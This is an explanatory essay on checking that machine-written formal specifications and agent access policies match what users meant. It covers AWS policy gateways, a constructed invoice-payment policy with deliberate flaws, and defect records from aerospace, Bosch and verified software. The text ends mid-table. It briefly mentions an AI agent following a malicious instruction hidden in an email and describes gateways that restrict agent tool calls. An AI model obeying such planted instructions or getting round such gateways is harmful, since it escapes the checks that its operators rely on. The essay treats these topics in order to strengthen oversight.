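# Checking that a machine-written specification matches what the user meant

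## What a specification is and what strict enforcement leaves open

A formal specification is a precise statement, in a language with fixed meaning, of what a program must and must not do. Specialists write specifications by hand, and recently language models have begun to draft them too. A person types a request in plain language, and a model translates it into logical formulas or access rules, a step researchers call autoformalization. Separate software then enforces those formulas or rules on a program or an AI agent (a language model that acts by calling software tools).

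Strict enforcement is appealing because the final check can be exact. A language model may misread an instruction or follow a malicious one hidden in an email, but a rule checker outside the model returns the same result for the same action every time. That result can still be wrong if the rules are wrong, so somebody has to decide whether the rules are right before they take effect.

Specialists disagree about what counts as a "specification". *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports that some participants at a September 2025 seminar used the word only for descriptions of expected behaviour, while others applied it to nearly every software artifact, including code. For someone who has to approve a machine's translation, the narrower sense is the useful one, extended to include formal plans and access policies.

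### The chain from intent to execution

Suppose an office manager wants an agent to handle supplier payments. The manager's intent is everything the manager wants to happen, including things too obvious to mention, such as not paying the same bill twice. The request is the text the manager types. The specification is the formal version of that text, and execution is what the agent then does:

intent → request → specification → execution

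Something can go wrong at each arrow. At the first, people leave things out of requests or choose words with two reasonable readings. At the second, the translator can misread a clear sentence. At the third, the agent can attempt something the specification forbids.

Strict enforcement checks only the third arrow, from the specification to what the program does. It can take the form of a proof that a program never departs from the specification, a policy engine that permits or refuses each action, or an interpreter that runs only a fixed plan. In every case, the enforcing software compares a program or proposed action with the specification. It doesn't receive the request, and it can't receive the intent, which exists only in somebody's head. So it can't catch a mistake made at either of the first two arrows, and it reliably enforces the specification that results.

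Some researchers doubt that turning written requirements into a formal specification is translation. In a talk that Chechik and colleagues summarise, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed questioned whether written requirements contain the information a formal version needs. Castillo-Effen's team gave people and AI agents the same task, designing search-and-rescue drones. The agents produced well-formed documents but lost track of context and settled details too early. The human designers drew on background knowledge and kept reformulating the problem until its meaning was stable.

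### Verification and validation

Software engineers have long distinguished verification, which means checking that a program or action meets the specification, from validation, which means checking that the specification matches the intent. Barry Boehm, a software engineer, phrased these as questions in 1984, and the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* still uses them: "am I building the right product?" for validation, and "am I building the product right?" for verification.

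Verification has good tools, including Lean and Dafny. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write code or mathematics, state claims about either, and have a machine check the proofs. Lean is a large program, but its creator, Leo de Moura, says in Lorica's *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026) that trusting a result means trusting only the kernel, the part that checks the proof. Dafny is a programming language in which the programmer writes conditions next to the code. A solver, which is a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true together or mean the same thing, then tries to prove that the code meets those conditions on every possible input.

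Validation has no equivalent of the kernel. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that the user is the only oracle for a specification, meaning the only source that can settle whether it is right. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, make the same point in mathematical terms. A solver can compare two formulas because both have a fixed meaning, but it can't compare a formula with what a person intends, because only that person knows the intent. Lahiri also calls validation the central bottleneck in getting reliable code out of AI, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

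### Too weak, too strong, faithful

Write P for the set of behaviours that a specification permits and I for the set that the user intends. For a function, a behaviour is a pair of input and output. For an agent it is a whole run: every action the agent took, in order. Then:

- The specification is too weak if P contains something outside I. It permits something unintended.
- The specification is too strong if I contains something outside P. It forbids something intended.

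A specification can be both at once. It is neither only when P = I.

Dai and colleagues give a small programming exercise that shows both faults. The task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and to return −1 if there is no such position. One machine-written specification is too weak because it accepts −1 for any list, as well as every correct answer. For the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the right answer is 1, counting positions from zero, but the specification also accepts the −1 returned by a buggy program that stops its search one step early. A different formula is too strong because it requires the list to drop at the position returned. This rules out −1 even for a list that never drops, where −1 is correct.

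Sorting is the classic case, and the mistake is easy to make. Someone asks for a program that puts a list of numbers in increasing order. The obvious specification requires the output ys to satisfy ys[i] ≤ ys[j] whenever 0 ≤ i < j < |ys|, where |ys| is the length of ys. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two elements to be out of order, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. A program that has to sort an array in place can't change the array's length, but it can still meet the specification without sorting. The University of Washington slide *Another classic mis-specification* shows a loop that overwrites the array with the numbers 1 to n.

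The specification also needs a condition tying the output to the input. *Lecture 3.2*, from a Northeastern University course, requires every value to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. Together with the ordering condition, this is right for whole numbers. It may still be too weak for records sorted by date, if the user wants records with the same date to keep their original order. It is also easy to make the specification too strict. If the ordering condition uses < instead of ≤, a list containing the same number twice has no acceptable output.

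Experts can also miss that a specification allows an empty result. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two arrays have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both arrays and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but an empty result satisfies it because it doesn't require the result to include the shared elements. The fix was to replace a one-way implication with a two-way one, so that an element is in the result if and only if it is in both arrays.

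Papers in this field usually use the terms "sound" and "complete" for these properties, but they differ on which is which. Dai and colleagues call a specification sound when it isn't too weak and complete when it isn't too strong. Lahiri uses the terms the other way round. Readers comparing results across papers therefore have to check each paper's definitions.

A specification is faithful if it has the same meaning as the request it was written from. If R is the set of behaviours the request describes, in the reading the user had in mind, then a faithful specification is one where P = R. Dai and colleagues assume that R = I, which makes a faithful specification neither too weak nor too strong. That assumption is reasonable for a programming exercise with a careful problem statement. It fails when the user needs something they left out of the request, and a faithful specification is then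 wrong.

### Systems that translate and then enforce

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a cloud service that does the whole sequence for AI agents. It became generally available in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), teams can write rules in natural language and have them automatically converted into Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. According to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, this is also meant for non-technical users, so the person approving a policy may never have read any Cedar.

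AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes the translation as a loop. A language model drafts the rules. The service builds a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools and rejects any rule that refers to a tool or argument that isn't in the schema. Automated analysis then turns each rule into a formula and looks for rules that permit everything, refuse everything or contain impossible conditions, and the findings guide corrections. Once the rules are approved, a gateway between the agent and its tools enforces them. The gateway refuses every call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it.

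AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says that the automatic checks identify policies that are "overly permissive" or "overly restrictive". These phrases can't mean "too weak" and "too strong", because the analysis has P but not I. It can find a policy that permits every discount on every order, because that looks wrong whatever the user wanted. But it can't detect the error in a policy that permits discounts from 40 items when the user meant 50.

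A Cedar rule depends only on the call the agent is making. Rules in Dogwood, a newer AWS language built on Cedar, can also depend on what the agent has already done, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains. Here too, a model translates the user's rules. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* works through a bank's rule that blocks a transfer if the total transferred in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. The bank's wording leaves open whether a failed transfer counts towards the total. The translator counted every attempt. AWS calls this the safer reading and advises the bank to specify in its own document whether failed transfers count. AWS's checks establish that a policy is well-formed and uses real tool names, but AWS notes that validation (in its narrower sense of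 the word) "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant".

The customer is guaranteed only that no call goes through the gateway unless the rules permit it. This guarantee depends on the agent having no other route to its tools, and on the numbers in a call meaning what the rule's author thought they meant. AWS warns that a limit of "$2,500" in a document and the amount field of a payment tool have to use the same units. If the tool counts in cents, a rule that compares the amount with 2,500 would set the limit at $25.

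At the start of December 2026 AWS added a second service, Greenlight, which is still in preview. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) quotes Ruba Borno, the AWS executive responsible for partner companies, describing it as a way for customers to "write agent rules in plain language and then enforce them". Her description leaves out the step of translating the plain language into enforceable rules. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a fuller account. A language model drafts policies from materials such as company procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags rules that conflict and finds paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. People approve the policies, and before accepting a change they can see which scenarios and which recorded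 calls it would block. This is relevant to validation because a manager who can't judge a formula may well be able to judge a blocked payment.

Greenlight's proofs rest on assumptions, several of which the analyst Frank Dickson describes in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026). The proofs assume that tools report accurately what they did, so they don't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". The permission check covers only the gateway that the customer names and doesn't rule out the agent reaching another one. A rule written for one spelling of a value misses other spellings. Dickson concludes that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is the right one.

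Verified programming uses a proof instead of the gateway these services rely on. A model drafts conditions in a language such as Dafny, a person or a model writes the code, and the verifier proves that the code meets the conditions for all inputs. This guarantee is broader because it holds before anyone runs the program. It still assumes that the conditions are right and that they describe the program's surroundings correctly. For this reason, *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) recommends small concrete tests even for proved code, and cites the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about one of his programs: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

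### A constructed example: the Friday invoices

Suppose the office manager types this request:

"Every Friday, pay the supplier invoices that are due. Ask me before paying more than 5,000 euros."

The policy below is an invented example with three deliberate flaws, written in a simplified notation modelled on Dogwood.

```
// Rule 1: pay invoices that are due
permit ( action == "pay_invoice" )
when { context.input.due_date >= context.system.now };

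// Rule 2: ask before paying more than 5,000 euros
forbid ( action == "pay_invoice" )
when { context.input.amount > 5000 }
unless temporal {
    formerly "request_approval"::response {
        input.invoice_id: context.input.invoice_id,
        output.approved: true
    }
};

// Rule 3: the agent may always ask for approval
permit ( action == "request_approval" );
```

Rule 1 lets the agent use the payment tool for some invoices. Rule 2 blocks payments above 5,000 euros unless the manager has already approved that invoice. The gateway blocks any action that no rule permits, so the agent needs Rule 3 to ask for approval.

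The policy doesn't mention Fridays because Dogwood, as AWS notes, has no condition for the day of the week. In this example, a calendar program starts the agent each Friday. The policy also can't make the agent pay the invoices, because a policy engine can only permit or refuse calls. An agent that never paid anybody would comply with all three rules, much as the empty list complies with the sorting specification.

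The following cases show the flaws with actual invoices, using Friday 4 December 2026 as the example date. The second and third cases assume that someone has already corrected the date comparison in Rule 1.

| Flaw | Case | What the policy does | What the manager wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed date comparison (translation slip) | 1,200 euros, due 1 December; 900 euros, due 18 December | Refuses the first, permits the second | Pay the first, hold the second |
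| Limit applies to each invoice (ambiguity) | Three invoices of 2,000 euros from one supplier, all due | Permits all three without approval | A question first, because the supplier would get 6,000 euros |
| No rule on duplicates (omission) | The same 1,200-euro invoice arrives twice | Permits both payments | Pay once |

The first flaw is a translation slip, an error in turning a clear request into a specification. An invoice is due once its due date has arrived, so the comparison should be `<=`. The one wrong character makes Rule 1 too strong, because it blocks overdue invoices, and also too weak, because it allows invoices that aren't due yet.

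Rule 2 is a reasonable reading of the English. "More than 5,000 euros" could apply to each invoice, to each supplier or to all of Friday's payments together. The manager meant each supplier, but the translator picked each invoice. The request was ambiguous, meaning it had two or more reasonable readings, and the resulting rule is too weak. AWS advises people writing such rules to state what a limit applies to, because "no more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by one caller or three against one account.

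The duplicate is a case of omission, where the user needs something the request never mentions. The policy matches the request but is still too weak, and comparing the two more carefully won't help because both leave out the same thing. Fixing this takes more than one extra line in the policy, because Dogwood's rules look back only within a single session. If each Friday's run is its own session, the rules can't catch a copy that arrives a week later, so the check has to go into the payment system.

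A gateway would enforce this policy without error. The manager would probably hear about the reversed date within days, when suppliers asked where their money was. The supplier who received the duplicate payment would not complain, and the log would record both payments as permitted.

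## Where errors enter: defect records and the bottleneck claim

If a gateway or a proof checker blocks every departure from the rules, any remaining failure most likely comes from the rules themselves. All three flaws in the Friday payments were in the rules. Lahiri calls validation the central bottleneck and argues that specifications matter more now because AI writes code faster than people can review it. Lahiri also calls the shortage of specifications a bottleneck, since a verifier can't check anything without one.

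Until recently, few industrial programmers attempted formal proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, attributed this to the work of writing them and expected AI to make formal verification mainstream. Less than a year later, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, judged that it had. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that now that proofs take less work, the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They write for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, so they have some commercial interest in the part that still needs experts. But their example is fair. Before proving anything about a queue that several parts of a program share, somebody has to decide which property matters (such as memory safety or first-in, first-out order), whether to assume the computer can run out of memory, and which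 operations are indivisible.

AI safety researchers had met the same problem earlier. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposed using three parts to guarantee an AI system's safety. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. A wrong specification makes the guarantee worthless, but so does a wrong world model.

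Critics of the bottleneck claim emphasize this. Keles writes that after a machine has checked a proof, a reader still has to trust the definitions, the model of the thing the proof is about, and the prover. A mistake in any of them can invalidate the result.

A formal model can be wrong without anyone noticing. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how etcd, a widely used data store, implements Raft, a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored near 100% for syntax but around 46% for agreement with the real code.

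Provers also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean bug, present in every stable version up to 4.33.1, that made a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear as checked. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), about a project in which AI agents built verified checkers for solvers, calls specifications "the remaining risk" and adds that nobody can prove them adequate. Yet reviewers of that project found a spurious proof that had slipped through between two trusted components reading the same text.

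Keles also doubts whether much of what people want can be specified at all. In Keles's comparison of software to a car, a database is like the engine, which has a simple, well-defined job. A user interface is like the seat, which designers shape using guidelines, customer demands and taste, with no formula for correctness. If that's right, validation isn't the limiting step for software like user interfaces, because there is no complete specification to validate. Payment rules are closer to the database, so this doubt applies less to them.

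Records of past failures give some idea of how much each of these sources of error matters. Most of these records predate machine-written specifications, so they describe what goes wrong when people write the requirements.

### What perfect conformance would have prevented in aerospace

The most useful record for this purpose comes from NASA. Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, sorted 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which software did something unwanted. Most involved spacecraft, rockets and aircraft, with a few well-known medical and commercial cases added. NASA teams answered the same questions about each one:

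- Could extra code have averted it? Yes for 22 incidents, or 40%.
- Was it a traditional programming mistake, such as a typing slip or a clash between processes running at once? Yes for 10 in the table of incidents, or 18%, though the paper's abstract gives 16%.
- Was it something nobody could reasonably have foreseen? Yes for 9, or 16%.

The categories behind these percentages overlap. All 9 unforeseeable incidents are among the 22 with missing code, and so is one of the programming mistakes, an Amazon cloud outage in 2020. Prokop calls the judgements subjective, and hindsight makes it easy to see what code to add.

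Absent code isn't quite the same as a missing requirement, either. In 2007 the computers of F-22 fighters crashed when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. Prokop asks whether somebody should have written a requirement about crossing it, and suggests that a realistic test might have been a better way to find the problem, since requirements in practice are rarely so detailed.

The table doesn't record whether the software broke its specification, so we can give only a rough range for how many of the 55 incidents would have been prevented if all this software had conformed perfectly.

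The low estimate includes only the programming mistakes, without the cloud outage, which also involved absent code. That gives 9 incidents, or 16%. The high estimate includes the 33 incidents that did not involve absent code, minus six that began with a bad command from an operator, because a program can follow its specification while carrying out a bad command. That leaves 27, or 49%. If the specifications had required the software to reject the bad commands, the high estimate would be 33, or 60%.

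Individual cases show that these limits are approximate. The loss of an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 counts as a programming mistake because a number overflowed in its navigation software. But the official inquiry found that the specification for the navigation unit left out Ariane 5's flight path, so conforming to it might not have saved the rocket. The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 does not count as a programming mistake, even though its ground software supplied figures in imperial units where the interface specification called for metric ones. Enforcing the specification would catch that kind of error. Some of the absent code may also have been called for in the written requirements but never implemented.

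So perfect conformance would have prevented perhaps a sixth to a half of these incidents, leaving at least half. The collection probably exaggerates the role of requirements, though, because it contains only errors that got past testing, and aerospace programmers catch many of their coding mistakes on the ground.

Robyn Lutz's 1993 study of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft has a similar limitation, because it covers 387 software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing, after they had tested the parts separately. According to Prokop's summary, the safety-related errors arose most often from requirements. Lutz also pointed to misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft, which can equally be classed as wrong specifications or as the wrong models and assumptions that the critics describe.

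### What goes wrong in written requirements

Incident records show how often requirements are to blame, but little about what is wrong with them. *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, by Langenfeld, Post and Podelski, examines what goes wrong by classifying all 588 defects that Bosch engineers reported in one product's system requirements over four and a half years. The product was a voltage converter for hybrid cars, with around 2,000 system requirements by the end. The count excludes coding errors, so it can't show what share of the project's bugs came from requirements.

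| Type of defect | Total | Found in requirements review | Found later | Average repair, if found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 205 | 175 | 30 | 12 hours |
| Incomplete | 154 | 135 | 19 | 17 hours |
| Ambiguous | 48 | 41 | 7 | 11 hours |
| Inconsistent | 31 | 22 | 9 | 29 hours |

The remaining 150 mostly concern housekeeping, such as requirements that engineers couldn't trace to their origin or easily modify. Altogether the engineers found 509 defects in review and 79 later.

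Both columns omit defects that nobody noticed, so the 87% is not a success rate for review. Only experiments with known errors can measure what reviewers miss.

Incorrect and incomplete requirements make up 61% of the total. Some of the incorrect ones look just like translation slips. The requirements contained 22 errors in calculations or comparisons, and 7 of these got past the review. Each of the 7 was a wrong sign or comparison symbol, like the reversed date check in the invoice policy. They took an average of eight hours each to repair.

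The incomplete requirements often left out a special case. One described the cooling fan but left out the fact that only some versions of the converter had a fan. An engineer who knows the product will spot the omission, but only by thinking about the product as well as the sentence. The office manager might spot a missing rule about duplicates in the same way.

Ambiguity accounts for only 8%, which may be an undercount. One of the Bosch examples is the word "average" in a requirement that doesn't state which samples to include. Two engineers can calculate different averages, both plausible, and neither will notice anything odd.

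Inconsistent requirements were rare, but nine of the 31 escaped review, a much higher proportion than for the other types in the table. The worst took 86 hours to fix because it involved 16 requirements spread over several documents. Langenfeld and colleagues recommend automated tools for this problem. Inconsistency is the only type in the table that a solver can look for without information about what the user wants.

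These results may not carry over to other projects. Even within this one, the boundaries between defect types are blurry: two classifiers agreed on only 75% of a sample of 16 defects. Langenfeld and colleagues also cite an earlier study of a much smaller system, in which about 60% of requirements defects were demands that nobody had stated, compared with the 26% classed as incomplete at Bosch. Bosch's process was unusually careful. A test engineer attended every review, and the requirements writers had in mind a restricted form of English that maps directly to logic.

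Incompleteness also ranked first in the NaPiRE (Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering) survey. Daniel Méndez Fernández, Stefan Wagner and colleagues asked 228 companies in ten countries about their main problems with requirements, and nearly half the respondents named incomplete or hidden requirements. The survey collected opinions rather than defect counts, and people may well remember a requirement they never received better than a comparison symbol they got wrong.

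### Two popular figures and where they come from

A much-copied pie chart assigns 56% of software defects to requirements and 7% to code. People who copy it usually credit James Martin, a computing consultant, and a 1984 book, but seldom say which projects it covers or how defects were assigned to requirements. The NASA table shows that the method of assigning defects can change the percentage by tens of points. The 56% figure might be right for some group of projects forty years ago, but it can't tell us how often a machine-written policy will be wrong.

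The claim that a late repair costs 100 times as much as an early one is better sourced. In *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), Barry Boehm plotted data from large projects at companies such as IBM and TRW, mostly from the 1970s. Correcting a requirements error after delivery cost up to about 100 times as much as correcting it at the start. For smaller projects, Boehm found that it cost only four to six times as much, but this result is rarely cited. Another version of the claim is attributed to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". In *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, Laurent Bossavit traced that version to course notes from an internal IBM training programme, with no published study behind them.

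Later data show smaller increases, or no consistent increase. At Bosch, the average repair took 3.4 hours for a defect found during further work on the requirements, 5.4 at design review, 16.5 at module test, 19.9 at system test and 22.7 once the converter was in a test vehicle, a roughly sevenfold increase. Tim Menzies and colleagues studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent evidence that issues became harder to resolve the longer they stayed in the project.

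All these ratios, including Bosch's, compare different defects. Those that remain until the vehicle test may be difficult ones that would have taken longer to fix at any stage, so the ratios don't show what an earlier review would have saved.

None of these studies measured the harm an error does before somebody notices it, which matters most for an AI agent. Correcting `>=` to `<=` in a payment policy takes a few seconds whether somebody notices the error on the first day or after six months. The harm depends on how much money the gateway has wrongly let through in the meantime and whether anyone can reverse the payments.

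### Bugs that survived a proof

Formally verified software is a better test of the bottleneck claim because verification has already dealt with execution. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. All three keep data consistent across several servers while messages get lost and machines crash, which is notoriously hard to program correctly.

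Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Users and developers of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs within a year. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, but the proofs do seem to have prevented protocol bugs.

Of the 16 bugs, 11 were in the shim layer, the unverified code between the proved part and the network or disk. Three were in the verification tools, including one that made the tools accept every program, and only two were in specifications.

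One of those two closely resembles the duplicate invoice. A server in the IronFleet system might receive the same request twice because the network duplicated a message. The program correctly carried out the request only once, but its specification was too weak to require this. Fonseca and colleagues could therefore disable the protection by changing seven lines of code, and the verifier still accepted the result. When Fonseca's team reported the gap, IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about it and didn't take the guarantee they had proved to include carrying out each request only once. Both sides read the formula the same way but disagreed about what users would expect from it.

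How much the count of 2 out of 16 weakens the bottleneck claim depends on what belongs to a specification. Fonseca and colleagues define it as the required behaviour together with the assumptions about the environment, and all 11 shim bugs were mismatches between the verified part's assumptions and the shim's behaviour. The Chapar system, for instance, used an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but sent its updates by a method that can lose or repeat them. Engineers could call that either a bad assumption or bad networking code. If every such mismatch counts as a specification error, the total rises from 2 to 13.

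The person approving an agent's policy faces the same question of scope. If a payment tool takes amounts in cents while the policy states them in dollars, that is a shim bug in this sense, and the approver can't find it by reading the policy.

Cryptographic software shows a similar pattern. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two libraries whose developers had used formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, and the other four were in the verified specification and proof code, including a wrong constant and a missing step in a calculation. In Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, a developer of one of those libraries recalls a decade in which bugs kept appearing in unverified components while large verified ones stayed free of them. Given Kobeissi's four cases, the absence of bugs in verified components is better treated as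 a strong tendency than as a rule.

Much the same happens when AI agents write the code and the proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a verified compression program with generated inputs. According to jmason.ie's post of the same title, 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program's own code. The testing found two bugs outside what the proofs cover, one of them in the runtime software that every compiled Lean program relies on.

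Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write a large collection of security software and prove 49,280 conditions about it. One module implements SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The published standard prescribes the order for combining several values into an encryption key, and the agent swapped two of them. Every proof went through and the connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. In another module, official test values exposed an encoder setting that was right for the smallest version of an algorithm and wrong for the larger ones.

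The encoder's specification may be better described as nearly empty, though Philipp presents the case as a correct proof of a wrong specification. For both modules, the agents had proved only that the program wouldn't crash from errors such as overflow, not that it calculated the right thing. The standards were clear and available, but the formal specifications omitted the relevant part. The developers could have stated the missing properties, so these are specification errors by any definition, and ordinary tests caught them.

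A specification can also be too strong. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build verified software, includes an audit in which agents try to prove that a specification is faulty. The audit found 38 confirmed defects, all in 9 of the 43 projects. These were specifications that the real code didn't meet, or that no code could meet. This kind of audit can't find the kind of weakness that Philipp ran into.

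### Why the specification's share rises

Let E be the number of failures in which execution departs from the specification, S the number that come from a wrong specification, and A the number that come from wrong assumptions or faulty trusted components. If each failure has one cause, the specification's share is

S / (E + S + A).

Strict enforcement pushes E towards zero. If 100 failures split into E = 60, S = 30 and A = 10, the specification's share is 30%. Removing all 60 execution failures raises that share to 75% (30 out of 40), even though there are still 30 specification failures and users are much better off.

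The NASA incidents show the same pattern. The 22 with absent code are 40% of the whole set. They would be 48% of what was left if perfect conformance had prevented only the 9 clearest programming mistakes, and 79% if it had prevented 27. A report that most remaining failures come from specifications is therefore not evidence that specifications have got worse. It does mean that more enforcement won't help much and that a developer would do better to look at S and A. In Fonseca's systems, A was larger than S unless mismatched assumptions count as part of the specification.

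A direct experiment avoids the problem with shares of defects. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) found that giving a coding agent a correct specification raised its success rate on real software issues from 85% to about 95%, but having the agent write its own specification did not improve the rate.

S need not stay constant. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than the small community of specialists who used to scrutinise it can read. Even if machines wrote specifications as well as experts do, that growth would put many more wrong ones in use.

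Enforcement can also turn a harmless mistake into a failure. If a clerk received the office manager's rules with the date comparison reversed, the clerk would see overdue bills piling up, guess what the manager had meant and pay them. With the same mistake, the gateway would block the payments every Friday until somebody corrected the rule.

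## Before translation: finding requests with more than one reading

If nobody settles an ambiguous phrase in a request before translation, the translator picks a reading, often without telling anyone, and the gateway applies that reading to every case. So it makes sense to check the request first, while it is still a few sentences of English, for phrases that two careful people would understand differently.

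### Kinds of ambiguity

Engineers who write software requirements took most of their categories of ambiguity from linguistics. In *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements* (2014), Massey, Rutledge and colleagues made a checklist of six types, based partly on a classification by Berry, Kamsties and co-authors. They tried it on a US regulation that sets requirements for electronic health-record software.

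| Type | Everyday example | Example from the regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical: a word or phrase has several meanings | "Melissa walked to the bank." | A "medication history for longitudinal care" could be the complete history or a shortened one |
| Syntactic: the grammar allows several structures | "Quickly read and discuss this tutorial." | In "electronically record, modify, and retrieve", the adverb may cover one verb or all three |
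| Semantic: words and grammar are clear, but the meaning depends on context | "Fred and Ethel are married." (To each other?) | "Compare two or more medication lists": by cost or by drug interactions, and for one patient or several? |
| Referential: the reader can't tell what a word or phrase refers to | "The boy told his father about the damage. He was very upset." | The rule covers each objective "with a percentage-based measure" but doesn't list them |
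| Vagueness: there are borderline cases | "Fred is tall." | Software must "attribute, associate, or link" a test result to a patient record, which may or may not mean showing them together |
| Incompleteness: a needed detail is missing | "Combine flour, eggs, and salt to make fresh pasta." | "Certain users" must be able to adjust warnings about drug interactions |

One sentence can belong to several of these types. Calling vagueness and incompleteness "ambiguity" is a loose use of the word, because a vague phrase may have no definite reading. Massey and colleagues include them because a programmer can't implement a vague or incomplete sentence without making a choice.

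An attentive reader can see that a sentence about "certain users" is incomplete and will want to know which users. The omission in the invoice example is harder to notice because nothing in the office manager's request points towards duplicate invoices.

### How far readers agree

Massey and colleagues gave the regulation to 17 graduate students on a privacy course, about half of them technologists and half more interested in policy or business. After a tutorial on the six types, the students had 50 minutes to mark up 23 paragraphs (104 lines). They found an average of 33.47 ambiguities each, about one for every three lines. Vagueness (9.8 per student) and incompleteness (9.0) were the most common types, while double meanings of the "bank" kind averaged only 2.6.

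That density is far higher than we would expect from the Bosch engineers' 48 ambiguous requirements, but the engineers recorded defects that somebody thought worth fixing, while the students marked anything that could be read two ways.

The students rarely agreed. On a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.32 for the number of ambiguities of each type and only 0.04 for whether a given paragraph was ambiguous at all. All the students called the same paragraph ambiguous, and all but one called a second one ambiguous, but they agreed little about the remaining 21. Training seems to have mattered. The policy group found 4.4 times as many lexical ambiguities as the technologists, while the technologists found 1.8 times as many cases of incompleteness as the policy group.

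The participants were students, and few had a legal background. Even so, one reviewer's opinion that a request is clear looks like weak evidence that it is. The students found subtle ambiguities that the researchers had missed despite going through the regulation many times. Massey and colleagues argue that no expert can overrule a reader who finds a statement ambiguous, since there is no objective standard for ambiguity. That's a sensible policy for collecting ambiguities, but it doesn't help decide which ones to ask the user about.

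The students didn't treat every ambiguity as an obstacle. For each paragraph, they also judged whether engineers should be able to build software that complied with the text. When students answered yes, they had marked an unintended ambiguity in the paragraph 48% of the time, compared with 89% when they answered no.

### Harmful and harmless ambiguity

In 2006, Francis Chantree and colleagues proposed a way to separate harmless ambiguities from harmful ones. They call an ambiguity innocuous if only one of its readings is reasonable, so that readers are unlikely to misunderstand one another, and nocuous if it has more than one reasonable reading, so that different readers may settle it differently. "Supplier invoices" is innocuous because, although it could mean invoices that the company sends to its suppliers, nobody who pays the invoices would read it that way. "More than 5,000 euros" is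 nocuous because it has at least three readings that a sensible person might act on.

Whether an ambiguity is harmful depends on the reader. If everyone in an office knows that its spending limits always apply per supplier, a request that leaves this out is harmless among colleagues but harmful when the reader is a language model that has never seen how the office works. A reviewer from the same office is unlikely to notice the ambiguity, because the request looks clear to anyone who knows the convention.

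Chantree and colleagues also distinguish ambiguities that people have noticed from those they haven't. The ambiguity in the invoice limit would cause little trouble if the translator flagged it. It is dangerous if the manager and the translator each see only one reading, and not the same one.

Some vagueness is deliberate. Lawyers write "reasonable" encryption because any algorithm they named might be obsolete in a few years. The health-records regulation requires that authorised users can see a patient's records "during an emergency" but doesn't define an emergency, and 13 of the 17 students thought the regulators had left the term undefined on purpose. To apply the rule, a policy engine needs a condition it can test, such as whether a doctor has pressed a button marked "emergency". The doctor then decides what counts as one. For phrases like this, the right translation may be a rule that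 sends the decision to a person, and a reviewer who demands an exact definition could make the specification worse.

### "Every request is followed by a grant"

Timing often causes harmful ambiguity, even in sentences with no vague words. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) opens with the requirement "every request is followed by a grant", which might describe a program that gives users access to a shared printer. The paper lists three readings: the grant must come in the same step as the request, in the next step, or at any later step.

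Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of steps, and it forces the writer to choose. In LTL, G means "at every step", X means "at the next step" and F means "at this step or some later one". The three readings become:

- same step: G(request → grant)
- next step: G(request → X grant)
- strict future: G(request → X F grant)

The formulas disagree about very simple runs of the program. In each run below, there is one request and one grant.

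| Run | Same step | Next step | Strict future |
|---|---|---|---|
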